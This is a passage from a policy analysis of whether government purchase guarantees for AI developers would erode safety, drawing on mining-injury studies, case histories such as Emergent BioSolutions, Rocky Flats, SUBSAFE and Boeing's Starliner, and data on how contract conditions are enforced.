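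- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent.
- In 2008, companies whose debts came due had trouble borrowing again.
- Throughout the period, swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

Cohn and Wardlaw scaled the results to a typical variation in cash flow (one standard deviation). On that scale, injuries fell by 8.7 percent with the tax windfall and 8.4 percent with higher oil income, and rose by 11.9 percent when debts came due.

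Each comparison has weaknesses. The oil test covers only 19 companies, and firms with a lot of debt due in 2008 already had different injury trends from the rest. But three unrelated events are unlikely to have all produced the same misleading result. Cohn and Wardlaw think safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits are slow to arrive and hard for managers to measure. That description also fits most precautions against severe AI harm.

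Borrowing can bring back financial pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces become more dangerous when a company breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders push it to cut costs. A developer that borrowed heavily against a government guarantee could end up in the same position if the rest of its business earned less than expected.

Investors can create similar pressure through quarterly targets. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or only just beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured in the first group and one in 27 in the second, a rate roughly 12 percent higher in the first group, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. Companies that only just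 reached the target seem to have worked their employees harder and cut spending on things such as training and supervision, though this comparison can't prove that the target caused the injuries. Guaranteed revenue probably wouldn't remove the pressure for long, because analysts would include it in their next forecast.

The link was weaker in companies with a lot of government business. Caskey and Ozel attribute this to governments often restricting or refusing bids from firms with poor safety records (*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). If they are right, the threat of losing public contracts gave managers a reason to protect workers even when profits were tight. A purchase guarantee that an AI developer would keep despite a bad safety record would not provide this incentive.

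Hummels, Munch and Xiang (2016), in *No Pain, No Gain*, studied longer-lasting growth in demand by following Danish manufacturers and their workers from 1995 to 2006. They used changes in transport costs and in foreign demand for particular products to identify export increases that the firms had not caused. When exports rose by 10 percent, women's chance of a severe injury at work rose by 6.35 percent, and both men and women worked longer hours. The 2025 version uses firm sales instead and finds more stress, depression, heart disease and strokes when sales rise. It estimates that the average worker's loss from extra sickness equals nearly a quarter of what she gains in earnings.

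Charles and colleagues point out that the price changes they study are short-lived, whereas the Danish export study concerns a permanent increase in demand. A guarantee lasting several years would be closer to the Danish case. The Danish results give little support to the idea that a firm with years to prepare will hire and train enough people to keep work safe.

### Paying by volume or paying a fixed sum

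A purchase guarantee can act like a higher metal price or like cash from a sister mine, depending on what triggers the payment. If the government pays per user, per query or for early delivery, each week of delay costs the developer more than it would without the guarantee. Paying the same yearly fee regardless of volume or release date does not raise that cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finished model earns its developer $20 million a week from commercial customers, and that a week's delay loses this money for good. Testing reduces the developer's expected losses from accidents by $120 million in the first week, $60 million in the second, $40 million in the third, and $120 million divided by *n* in week *n*. The developer tests for six weeks, because the sixth week reduces expected losses by $20 million, which is exactly what it costs.

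| Government contract | Cost of another week of testing | Weeks of testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | 6 |
| $10 million for each week the model is in use | $30 million | 4 |
| $520 million a year, whatever the release date | $20 million | 6 |
| $10 million for each week of testing | $10 million | 12 |

The weekly payment and the fixed yearly fee cost the government about the same, but the weekly payment cuts testing by a third. The yearly fee leaves testing unchanged in this example and could lengthen it if the developer had been short of money. Paying for each week of testing looks best, but it gives the developer a reason to prolong cheap tests that find nothing, so the government would have to check what the tests involved.

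A fee only counts as fixed if speed doesn't affect who receives it. In the race example, a lump sum for the winner increased the incentive to hurry, even though it didn't depend on volume. Renewals can cause the same problem. A developer has a reason to hurry, however this year's fee works, if it expects the agency to renew with whichever company has the most capable model next year.

The price floor for the rare-earth company MP Materials is a payment by volume, because the company earns more with every kilogram it produces. Its guaranteed yearly earnings are closer to a fixed sum. A government could guarantee an AI developer's earnings without setting a price floor, but it would then need another way to ensure that the developer delivered a useful service.

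The mining figures also suggest that a small contract would add few accidents. If payment by volume made a developer's output 5 percent more valuable, and AI accidents responded as injuries per miner do, accidents would rise by less than 1 percent. Nobody knows whether AI accidents respond that way.

Where payment by volume is unavoidable, the government can raise the cost of accidents along with the payment. In the mining model, the mine's output depends only on the ratio *p*/*κ*, so if the price and the cost of an accident both rise by half, output and training don't change. In the example, the weekly payment raises the developer's income from release by half. If the contract also raised the developer's accident losses by half, through repayments or lost orders, week *n* of testing would be worth $180 million divided by *n*, and the developer would go back to six weeks of testing. Charles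 and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators might vary the severity of enforcement with demand.

Raising the cost of accidents can make coal mines safer, but it can also reduce output. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015) studied mines near the site of a disaster, which raises what other mines expect to pay for future accidents. In the second year after a disaster in the same state, accident rates fell by 18 to 80 percent and productivity fell by 11 percent. The lost output was worth about two and a half times as much as the injuries avoided. A government that made AI accidents more expensive for developers should expect slower releases. To justify the policy, it would need to believe that the harms prevented were larger, relative to the lost output, than those in coal mining.

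### Where the comparison with mining breaks down

The average mine in the metals study reported almost two injuries a quarter, so a manager who takes too few precautions finds out fairly soon. Severe AI accidents may be rare, so a frontier developer could skimp on precautions for years, see nothing go wrong and conclude that they were unnecessary. This probably makes payment by volume more dangerous in AI than in mining.

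Some evidence points in the other direction. Injuries that killed or disabled miners or kept them off work rose by 0.05 percent after a 1 percent price rise, about a third of the increase for all injuries. Mines may keep up their most important precautions when they are busy, and AI developers might too. A single AI disaster could also ruin the company responsible, which an ordinary mine injury almost never does.

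When accidents are rare, a buyer has to judge a developer by its practices, but a developer with no recorded violations could still be running a serious risk. *Exploring the differences between violations and accidents* (2026) challenges the common assumption that violations and accidents measure the same thing, and suggests that inspecting more firms may do more good than raising penalties.

Mine accidents are also hard to hide. US law requires two regular inspections a year at surface mines and four at underground mines. Inspections seem to make workplaces safer. Companies that California's safety agency chose at random for inspection had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than companies it didn't inspect, according to Claims Journal's *Study* (2012). Secrecy makes the pressure to hurry more harmful, because an AI developer that can conceal a near miss or the theft of a model loses less from the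 failure, and a contract can't penalize what the buyer never learns about.

The victims also differ. Injured miners work for the company, which must compensate them and may have to offer higher wages to attract people to dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's market value was 6.1 percent lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher, although poor management might explain both. Most victims of a severe AI accident would not work for the developer. In the mining model, the number of extra accidents a firm accepts for its last unit of output is *p*/*κ*, so a firm that bears a tenth of the cost accepts ten times as many. Extra cash would also improve safety less than it does in mining, because a developer that pays nothing for a harm has no financial reason to buy even cheap precautions against it.

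Mines also don't race each other for customers as AI developers do, because a copper mine sells at the world price whether or not its neighbor expands. The mining results therefore don't reflect the fear of losing customers to a faster rival. A volume contract that several developers were competing for could do more harm than the mining estimates imply.

Toxic pollution is a closer match for harm to outsiders, and the evidence on government customers is more encouraging there. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Government Procurement and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied 793 US companies from 2001 to 2019. When a member of Congress takes over an important committee, companies based in that member's state often receive more federal contracts. The study found that these companies then cut their toxic emissions by 29.7 percent compared with similar companies elsewhere. They trained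 more staff in environmental management and invested more in preventing pollution, but didn't reduce production. The contracts had no clear effect on how easily the companies could raise money. More generally, the link between federal contracts and lower emissions was stronger for companies that had longer contracts or depended more on government sales.

Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to the government's monitoring of its suppliers. Federal purchasing rules tell agencies to consider pollution, and companies with recent environmental violations win fewer contracts. The 29.7 percent estimate may be too high, because a powerful committee chair can bring a state benefits besides contracts, and because the plants report their own emissions. But the study suggests that a government customer can make a company take more care to avoid harming people who are neither its workers nor its customers.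 The government could do this partly because plants must list their toxic releases in a public register every year. An agency buying AI has no comparable figure for how well a developer guards its models against theft.

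## Case histories of guaranteed suppliers and safety

Official investigators can sometimes find out what a buyer knew before something went wrong and why it kept paying, because they can read a company's emails and question its managers. Accident statistics seldom include this information. Investigators have uncovered it for a vaccine plant in Baltimore, a nuclear weapons plant near Denver and NASA's purchase of flights for astronauts, all of which ran into serious trouble while relying on government money. The US Navy's submarine safety program is a useful contrast because its record is very good.

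### Emergent BioSolutions

In May 2020, the US government gave Emergent BioSolutions a $628 million contract to reserve part of its Baltimore plant for making Covid-19 vaccines. Because the government was paying for capacity, Emergent could earn money before it had made a usable dose. Johnson & Johnson then hired the company to make its vaccine for $482 million, and AstraZeneca hired it for $174 million.

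The government's contract had a clear safety term that required Emergent to keep the reserved capacity ready for production under "current good manufacturing practices", the federal quality rules for medicines. These rules already had experienced inspectors, unlike most conditions a government might set for AI.

*The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report from the US House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes five reviews of Emergent's plant between April and July 2020, all of which found serious problems. Two took place before the government signed the contract. In one, BARDA, the federal agency that funds medicines for emergencies, found a "failure of quality systems". In the other, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found untrained employees and poor safeguards against contamination. In June the FDA told Emergent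 that it did not consider the plant "ready to support commercial operations". The government added $30 million to the contract in July, and Emergent began making AstraZeneca's vaccine the same month without having fixed all the problems.

Microbes spoiled seven batches that autumn. In February 2021, just before an FDA visit, Emergent employees removed the tags that marked some of Johnson & Johnson's batches as suspect, which a consultant wrote was done "to avoid drawing attention". In March the company told the government that it had contaminated millions of doses. Congressional staff counted nearly 400 million destroyed doses, including some that expired in quarantine. In August 2022 the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis raised the total to 525 million. The company awarded a handful of executives at least $3 million in bonuses while the plant was throwing doses away, according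 to Michigan Public's *Lawmakers Grill Vaccine Factory Executives About Manufacturing Mistakes* (2021).

After the March contamination, the government halted production until July and stopped paying. It terminated the contract in November 2021. It avoided $320 million in further payments but had already paid $330 million. It didn't try to recover that money, because the FDA had cleared some of the vaccine for use.

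Emergent was paid despite failing one review after another, so for most of a year the reviews gave it little financial reason to improve. Makers of pneumococcal vaccine, however, received no subsidy until they had passed their reviews. An AI contract that required safety tests but paid the developer regardless of the results would likewise give the developer little financial reason to improve.

The government had more freedom to stop Emergent in 2021 than in 2020. By 2021 Americans were receiving vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna, whereas in May 2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work or where manufacturers could make enough of them.

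### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy owned the plant and contracted Rockwell International to run it. The department was the only customer and reimbursed Rockwell's costs, so the company had little risk of losing orders or having to pay for cost overruns. Rockwell could also earn award fees, which were bonuses based on how the department rated its performance.

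The Department of Energy rated Rockwell on environmental protection, safety and health at Rocky Flats, but production counted for more. The department gave Rockwell good ratings and $26.8 million in award fees for fiscal years 1986 to 1988 despite significant problems at the plant, according to GAO's *DOE's Award Fees at Rocky Flats Do Not Adequately Reflect Environmental, Safety* (1989). Department headquarters neither reviewed nor approved the ratings.

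A combined rating lets a contractor make up for poor safety with high output. Suppose, with invented weights, that production counts for 70 percent and safety for 30 percent. A contractor that scores 95 on production and 50 on safety gets 81.5 overall. If it moves staff from safety to production, gaining 2 points on production and losing 4 on safety, its overall rating rises to 81.7. A minimum score for safety would prevent this, provided the buyer was willing to withhold the whole fee from a contractor that fell short.

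In June 1989 federal agents raided the plant. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to five felonies and five misdemeanors (*Report charges feds pulled punches on criminal probe*). The company agreed to pay $18.5 million, then the second-largest fine for illegal pollution in the United States (*Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*, The Christian Science Monitor). The fine equaled about 70 percent of the award fees it had earned in three years.

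People who examined the case disagreed about how much wrongdoing the plea covered. A congressional panel thought that prosecutors had settled for too little and had shielded Rockwell and its workers from further charges. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the grand jurors had wanted to indict five Rockwell managers, three managers at the department, Rockwell itself and EG&G, the company that took over the plant. Prosecutors had already been negotiating the plea for nine months. In its own report, Federal District Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) accused the department and its contractors of an "on-going criminal enterprise". The jurors therefore blamed the buyer as well as the supplier, though no court tested their accusation.

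The department suspended work at the plant in November 1989. More than two years later, the department's local managers still had to settle potentially significant safety issues before plutonium work could resume, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1992). GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1989) recommended that headquarters approve all award fees. The award fee system remained contentious under the new contractor, EG&G, and members of Congress asked for another investigation. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1992) found that EG&G had earned a fee because its rating was increased.

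Rockwell could bill the government for its precautions, but that evidently wasn't enough. Precautions still took up workers' and managers' time, and the department gave greater rewards for using that time to produce weapons parts. A frontier developer with a cost-reimbursement contract might behave similarly if its bonus or chance of renewal depended mainly on what its models could do.

### Submarines after the *Thresher*

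The submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The US Navy then had no authoritative guide to submarine safety, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains its ships. After the sinking, the Navy reviewed its designs and specifications and created the Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE.

The program doesn't guarantee anyone an order. But the Navy is the only buyer of American nuclear submarines and will need them for decades, so the few companies that can build them have a fairly secure customer. They also have nobody else to sell to if the Navy rejects their work.

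SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep seawater out of the hull and let the crew surface a flooding submarine. For these parts, a builder must prove, whatever its reputation, that it used the correct material and installed it correctly. This proof must be what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning recorded facts, such as measurements and test results, that somebody else can verify. By the same standard, a frontier developer would have to satisfy a safety condition with records that an assessor could check, not just a statement that it had tested a model.

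The Navy audits both the product and the supplier. Navy slides published by the National Academies describe certification audits, which examine a particular submarine before it may go on sea trials or operate without restrictions, and functional audits, which examine a shipyard's policies, procedures and practices. Functional audits would be useful for AI because a developer changes its models much faster than its procedures and practices.

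The slides also list "separation of powers" among the program's principles. The manager responsible for delivering a submarine can't certify it alone. A separate technical authority sets the requirements, and safety and quality staff check whether the builder has met them. Sullivan headed the office with authority over the program's technical requirements when he described the program to a congressional committee in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). An official in that position can reject a weak joint without having to answer for the submarine's late delivery.

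The Navy lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine in the program's first 50 years, according to Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired its oversight committee. Before the *Thresher* sank, the Navy had lost submarines outside combat fairly often. Some of the improvement probably came from better designs and equipment, since many of the submarines lost earlier were much cruder. Orzalli was judging a program he had helped to run, but a lost submarine is hard to hide or redefine, so the basic record is more trustworthy than most safety statistics.

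NASA closely studied SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, in 2002. The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) suggested that NASA consider the Navy's approach to retaining knowledge, which included permission to hire more staff. Two decades later, investigators found that NASA knew too little about a spacecraft it was buying.

### NASA's commercial crew contracts

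After the Space Shuttle's last flight in 2011, NASA depended on Russia to carry its astronauts to the International Space Station. In 2014 it signed fixed-price contracts with two American companies, worth up to $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. Each company would develop and own a spacecraft, and NASA would buy rides. By the time of GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), NASA had ordered six missions from each company.

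The order was less firm than it looked. NASA turned two of Boeing's six missions into options in November 2025 and made them available again in 2026, according to *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026).

NASA had to certify a company's spacecraft before the company could fly regular crewed missions. The company first submitted data to show that it had met each requirement, then flew its tests, including one with astronauts aboard. Because certification came after these tests, the rule protected the crews of regular missions better than the crew of the test flight. A purchase contract for AI could have the same gap if its safety condition applied only when the developer delivered the finished model, because a dangerous model might cause harm during testing.

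NASA did its own checks of the work, but deliberately chose to be less involved than in its earlier spacecraft programs. GAO found that NASA had no consistent way to estimate the chance that a crew member would die or suffer permanent disability, so different parts of the agency could accept different levels of risk. GAO also found conflicting roles in the program's safety oversight, a problem the Navy's separation of powers is meant to prevent.

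In April 2018 a NASA analysis predicted that Boeing would finish certification about a month before SpaceX. SpaceX was certified in 2020 and had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026, when Boeing was still uncertified. After Boeing's first uncrewed test went wrong in 2019, NASA planned to place staff with the company's software team and carry out more software audits. The worst problems on the crewed test in June 2024, however, were in the hardware. Five thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule cut out as it approached the International Space Station, and the crew temporarily could not fully control its movement. Emily B reports that investigators blamed overheating and a defect that let valve seals swell and restrict the flow of propellant.

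NASA sent Starliner home without its two astronauts, who returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025 after a mission that was supposed to last as little as eight days. In February 2026, NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

The investigations criticized NASA as much as Boeing. The NASA inspector general's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because the company had long experience and used components that had flown before. NASA accepted unrealistic schedules and didn't use its limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator training. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency's "limited-touch"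 approach had left it without the knowledge to certify the spacecraft confidently. The investigation report, quoted by the blog Behind the Black, likewise blames a "hands-off approach" at the start of the contracts.

Limited oversight can't be the whole explanation, because SpaceX succeeded under the same kind of contract. The inspector general's finding about overconfidence explains more. NASA seems to have treated Boeing's reputation as partial evidence of safety, which the Navy's rules don't allow. A government might make the same mistake with a well-known AI developer that has already delivered good models.

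Fixed prices made Boeing pay for much of the delay, and its extra costs passed $2 billion in 2025. Such costs are a strong reason to avoid failures, but a company on a fixed price can also save money by testing less. NASA weakened the incentive by paying more than it had to. It agreed to pay $287.2 million above Boeing's fixed prices for four missions, partly to keep the company in the program, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019). NASA didn't give SpaceX a chance to propose a solution, although SpaceX had previously offered to build its spacecraft faster.

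NASA also paid for some missions too early. In 2026 the inspector general questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing because NASA had authorized flights that were not yet certain to happen. Starliner still had to be certified before flying those missions, but Boeing could collect part of the money first. Elizabeth Howell (2026) reports in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* that the inspector general recommended delaying payments until Starliner is certified, and that NASA agreed.

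Having two suppliers had mixed effects on safety. SpaceX could bring the stranded astronauts home, so NASA could refuse to put them back on Starliner. But NASA also concluded that its wish for two suppliers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during the flight and just after it. A second supplier strengthens the buyer's position once its product works, but until then the buyer has a reason to want that product approved.

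That reason has become stronger since SpaceX announced plans to retire its capsule. In September 2026 NASA said it would spend another $359 million to improve Starliner and certify another rocket to launch it, according to ABC News' *NASA ramps up support to get Boeing's astronaut capsule flying after fiasco* (2026). But NASA kept its safety condition that Boeing fly cargo first. That mission is now planned for January 2027, and astronauts won't fly on Starliner again until 2028.

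### What separates the good outcomes from the bad

| Supplier | Buyer's expertise | Power to refuse | Payment | Alternative supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Strong, but the government went ahead anyway | Government used it after the contamination | Much of it before the plant was fit for production | Other vaccines by 2021 |
| Rocky Flats contractors | Poor control of contractors | Held by a department that wanted the weapons | Costs reimbursed, with bonuses mainly for production | No ready substitute |
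| Submarine builders | Strong | Shared with officials outside the delivery program | Not tied to certification alone | Very few |
| SpaceX | Limited | Held by NASA | Fixed price, with certification before regular missions | Russia, at first |
| Boeing | Limited, and NASA left some data unused | Held by NASA | Fixed price, but some payments too early | SpaceX from 2020 |

Inspectors seem to need authority as well as expertise. The government's inspectors understood Emergent's plant very well, but their warnings changed little until the contamination. In the Navy's program, the experts also have a say in whether the submarine can go to sea. For AI, a government would therefore need both a good testing institute and someone with the power to block acceptance of a model, either the testers or an official who didn't depend on the purchase going ahead.

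Payment after certification would have helped most at Emergent, where the government lost $330 million in leverage before it acted. Delaying payment matters less for submarines, whose builders receive much of their money during construction. The Navy can still refuse to let an uncertified submarine operate, and a builder that wants future orders has to fix it. A frontier developer with many other customers would have less reason to care about one agency's refusal, so delaying payment would probably matter more in an AI contract.

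A buyer can more easily refuse a supplier's product when it has a usable alternative, as NASA did when it brought its astronauts home with SpaceX instead of on Boeing's Starliner. A government buying AI would lose that advantage if its guarantee to one developer drove the others out of the government market.

The cases also differ in who would get hurt. The Navy and NASA were protecting their own people, and a failure would have been immediate and public. Much of the pollution at Rocky Flats threatened outsiders, and the buyer rewarded the contractor until law enforcement intervened. Severe AI accidents would mostly harm outsiders too, so an agency buying AI might have weaker reasons to insist on safety than the Navy has with submarines.

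Four chosen cases can't show how often guaranteed suppliers cut corners, or whether any of these features would improve safety at an average supplier. Statistics on contractor violations are better suited to those questions. Congress and inspectors general mostly investigate failures, so their reports rarely include companies that took risks and didn't fail. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In 2019 NASA's inspector general reported significant problems with parachutes, propulsion and escape systems at both Boeing and SpaceX, and a reader then would have had trouble telling which company was heading for a serious mishap.

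The cases also don't show what the suppliers would have done without government money. An Emergent executive had been warning colleagues about poor quality "for a few years" before June 2020, so the government's contract didn't create the problem. But the contract may have made the consequences much larger by bringing so much production to a plant that wasn't ready.

In each failure, the buyer was in a hurry. The government needed vaccines during a pandemic, the Department of Energy wanted weapons during the Cold War, and NASA wanted to stop relying on Russia. But SpaceX succeeded under much the same pressure as Boeing. The failures also had other causes, including untrained workers, a badly designed seal and a bonus system that favored production. Hurry probably did the most damage by making buyers tolerate known problems. For example, BARDA reported the failure of Emergent's quality systems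 on April 1, 2020, and the government signed the contract less than eight weeks later.

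## How often conditions on public contracts are enforced

The US government has attached conditions on safety, wages and hiring to its contracts for decades, so auditors and economists can study what happens when a supplier breaks them. Agencies rarely stop buying from the supplier. They more often accept a smaller remedy, such as back pay or a plan to fix the problem, and its effect on the supplier's behavior depends a lot on whether anyone checks for compliance.

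### The buyer's remedies

An agency can screen companies before it signs a contract. The contracting officer, who awards the contract, must first decide that the company is "responsible", meaning it has the organization, skills and record to do the work. In most large competitive purchases, the officer must also compare how well the bidders performed on earlier contracts.

Once work starts, the agency can inspect it. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which manages military construction, won't let building begin until it has accepted the contractor's accident prevention plan. According to GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2019), the Corps then requires daily safety inspections, and its officials must stop any work that puts someone in imminent danger.

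If inspectors find a violation, the agency can withhold money it still owes until the contractor corrects the problem. It can also demand repayment, which is usually harder, or make the contractor compensate the people it harmed.

The government can exclude a company from new contracts by suspending it during an investigation or debarring it for a fixed period. For breaking the law on service workers' pay, that period is three years. Debarment doesn't automatically end a company's existing contracts.

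The government can also sue under the False Claims Act, and a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. In 2018 Computer Sciences Corporation paid nearly $390,000 to settle one such case, according to *Federal Contractors Are Violating Workers’ Rights and Harming the U.S. Government*, a report by the advocacy group Center for American Progress Action Fund. The complaint alleged that the company had falsely certified in 2012 that a medical records system for workers at a nuclear site was fully operational. The company did not admit liability.

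An AI developer that certified safety tests it had never run would face the same risk. But a developer that truthfully reported bad results and released the model anyway would not have lied, so the contract would need a separate penalty for releasing a model after bad results.

### What contracting officers could see

GAO's 2019 audit examined 192 companies with large Pentagon contracts for manufacturing or construction. Federal or state safety inspectors had visited 106 of them over five years and cited 83 for at least one violation. They found serious violations at 52 companies, meaning violations that could well have led to death or serious injury and that the employer knew or should have known about. Inspection records for some of these violations describe accidents that killed seven workers and put 20 in the hospital.

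Regulators fined the 83 companies a total of about $1.2 million over the five years. In 2017 alone, the Pentagon committed about $113 billion to contracts with them, or roughly $94,000 for every dollar of fines.

These figures don't show that defense contractors are less safe than other companies. GAO didn't compare the two groups, and it chose very large contractors, which have more sites to inspect. It also couldn't tell whether the violations happened during defense work. Another GAO audit, reported by HSToday, found that regulators cited about 1 percent of defense contractors for willful or repeated safety, health or fair labor violations between 2015 and 2019.

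GAO's 2019 audit showed how little contracting officers knew about companies' safety violations. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, had the employer's tax number for only about a third of inspections in these industries, so anyone checking a bidder often had to search by name. GAO searched for 66 companies by name and couldn't tell whether 18 of them had ever been inspected. None of the contracting officials for the six contracts that GAO studied closely had looked for violations on OSHA's website, and several didn't know that it listed them.

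The Corps of Engineers did better because it rated construction contractors on safety at the end of each contract. Before awarding one of the contracts in the audit, its officials found criticism of the company's safety record in earlier ratings and checked what the company had done about it. GAO recommended that the Pentagon consider similar ratings for other dangerous industries. According to GAO, the Pentagon reviewed the idea in early 2020 and concluded that new requirements would go against the deregulatory policy of the time.

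A company with a poor safety record may also do other work badly. The Center for American Progress Action Fund looked at 49 contractors that had received some of the largest safety penalties or back-pay awards between 2007 and 2012. It found that 14 of them later had significant problems on government contracts, such as overbilling or defective equipment. Without a comparison with law-abiding contractors, it is unclear whether 14 is unusually high.

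Companies can take advantage when officials don't share what they know. *The impact of information frictions within regulators* finds that firms caught breaking safety rules in one US state went on to break fewer rules there but more in other states. The first violation didn't prompt OSHA to inspect the firm's sites elsewhere, and fines for later violations were lower in other states. Matching company names would be easy in AI because there are few frontier developers, but one agency could still miss a failure that a developer had reported only to another.

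### How rarely violators lost their contracts

The Service Contract Act requires federal contractors to pay security guards, janitors and other service workers at least the wages and benefits that are standard in their area. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2020) examined how the Department of Labor enforced the act over six years. The department completed 5,261 cases and found violations in 3,562. It barred 60 employers from new federal contracts, or about one for every 59 cases with violations.

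Even repeat offenders usually kept their access to contracts. In at least 379 cases the employer had broken labor law before, and the department debarred the employer in 19 of them, about 5 percent. GAO identified 622 violators that later won new federal contracts worth more than $35 billion. Officials explained that debarment is slow, their staff is limited and they can use other tools. In a 2023 update, the department reported only four debarments in the previous year, according to GAO.

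Requests to withhold payment often failed too. The department asked contracting agencies to withhold money 204 times, and they did so 90 times. They withheld $4 million of the $23 million requested. GAO didn't analyze why so many requests failed. One plausible reason is that agencies have little to gain from a dispute with the companies that guard and clean their buildings.

Back pay worked much better. Employers agreed to pay about $224 million and eventually paid 98 percent of it. But back pay is a weak deterrent, because an employer that gets caught pays only what it already owed. Suppose an employer saves $100,000 by underpaying its workers and has a 50 percent chance of getting caught. On average it repays $50,000 and keeps $50,000. If the government debars one in 59 of the employers it catches, debarment would have to cost the employer about $6 million in lost profit to offset that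 gain.

Exclusion may be rare because the threat of it deters violations, but investigators found violations in two-thirds of their cases. The rate among all service contractors is probably lower, because many investigations start with a complaint. Still, the threat clearly didn't deter the employers who committed these violations.

### Oversight and the type of contract

A buyer can leave some enforcement to an independent regulator, but the contract may affect how closely the regulator oversees the contractor. In *Unraveling the Impact of Distributed Government Authority*, Abdurakhmonov, Yu and Shi (2026) combined data on Pentagon contracts with data on OSHA's oversight of the contractors to study the oversight that OSHA carries out at its own discretion. OSHA carried out less of this oversight for contractors with fixed-price contracts and more for those with cost-plus contracts, under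 which the government reimburses costs.

Abdurakhmonov and colleagues attribute the difference to regulators worrying less that a fixed-price contractor will take advantage of the government, since the contract has a set budget and follows extensive vetting. For safety, regulators should worry more about fixed-price contractors, because they have more to gain by skimping on precautions. The type of work may also explain part of the result, because agencies tend to use cost-plus contracts for new and uncertain projects, which could be more dangerous.

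The finding has mattered more since April 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to make fixed-price contracts the default, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. AI regulators should probably not assume that someone has already checked a developer's precautions because it has a fixed-price government contract.

More oversight can also make projects slower and more expensive. Marginal Revolution's *Oversight of cost overruns does not always help* (2019) quotes the summary of a study of 262,857 federal projects. The study used a rule under which procurement officers actively oversee projects above a certain budget and waive most checks below it. Oversight increased delays by 6 to 14 percent and cost overruns by about 1.5 percent, and it was most obstructive for contractors new to public work. These results concern time and money, not safety. In AI, some delay may be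 the purpose of an inspection, but delay caused by paperwork does not improve safety.

### From self-certification to outside assessment

The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules are probably the closest match for a condition on how well a developer guards its models against theft. They require contractors to protect sensitive defense information on their own computers. At first the Pentagon let contractors certify their own compliance.

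In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they weren't consistently following cybersecurity rules. Some lacked multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and the auditors also found poor handling of known software weaknesses and poor protection of sensitive information. The Pentagon then changed its approach, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). Under the current version of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, many contractors must have an independent assessment to remain eligible for contracts.

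Mitch and colleagues at the research organization RAND compared security rules across several US industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Self-assessment had failed in health care too. When the government began auditing a sample of organizations that hold patient records, it found that violations were widespread and that many organizations lacked basic safeguards.

Outside checks also need enough skilled people. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of federal health privacy investigators fell by 30 percent, to 60 at one point, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. In the payment card industry, some of the automated scanners companies use to show compliance missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. The federal program that approves cloud computing services became so slow that some agencies used services it hadn't approved.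 An agency that urgently wanted a new AI model might be tempted to do the same.

Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but companies can treat them as a checklist. The government's security program for chemical plants instead set 18 broader standards, such as deterring theft, and each plant wrote its own security plan for regulators to review. This approach suits companies that differ a lot, but regulators need the expertise to recognize a bad plan. Rules written this way can still become outdated. An outside review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. The program's legal authority then expired in 2023.

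Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on security performance to say which set of rules produced the best security. They had better evidence on whether companies complied, and it gives strong reasons not to rely on a developer's own assurances.

Companies can also avoid conditions that apply only to government suppliers by giving up government work. A company that finds the rules for classified work too expensive can do this, whereas a nuclear operator can't run a plant without a license. A frontier developer with many commercial customers could also give up its government contract, unless the contract was worth more than the cost of meeting its conditions. This is one of the better arguments for a large purchase guarantee.

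### Hiring rules that changed contractors

Contract conditions can change how companies behave. In 1965 President Johnson issued Executive Order 11246, which required federal contractors to take steps against discrimination in hiring. Larger contractors had to write affirmative action plans and track their progress in closing racial gaps, and they could lose their contracts if they lagged, according to the American Economic Association (2017).

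In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Miller (2017) used differences in when workplaces came under, and later left, affirmative action rules for government contractors. Within five years of a workplace first coming under the rules, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the rules stopped applying. Miller argues that this was partly because employers had improved how they screened job applicants.

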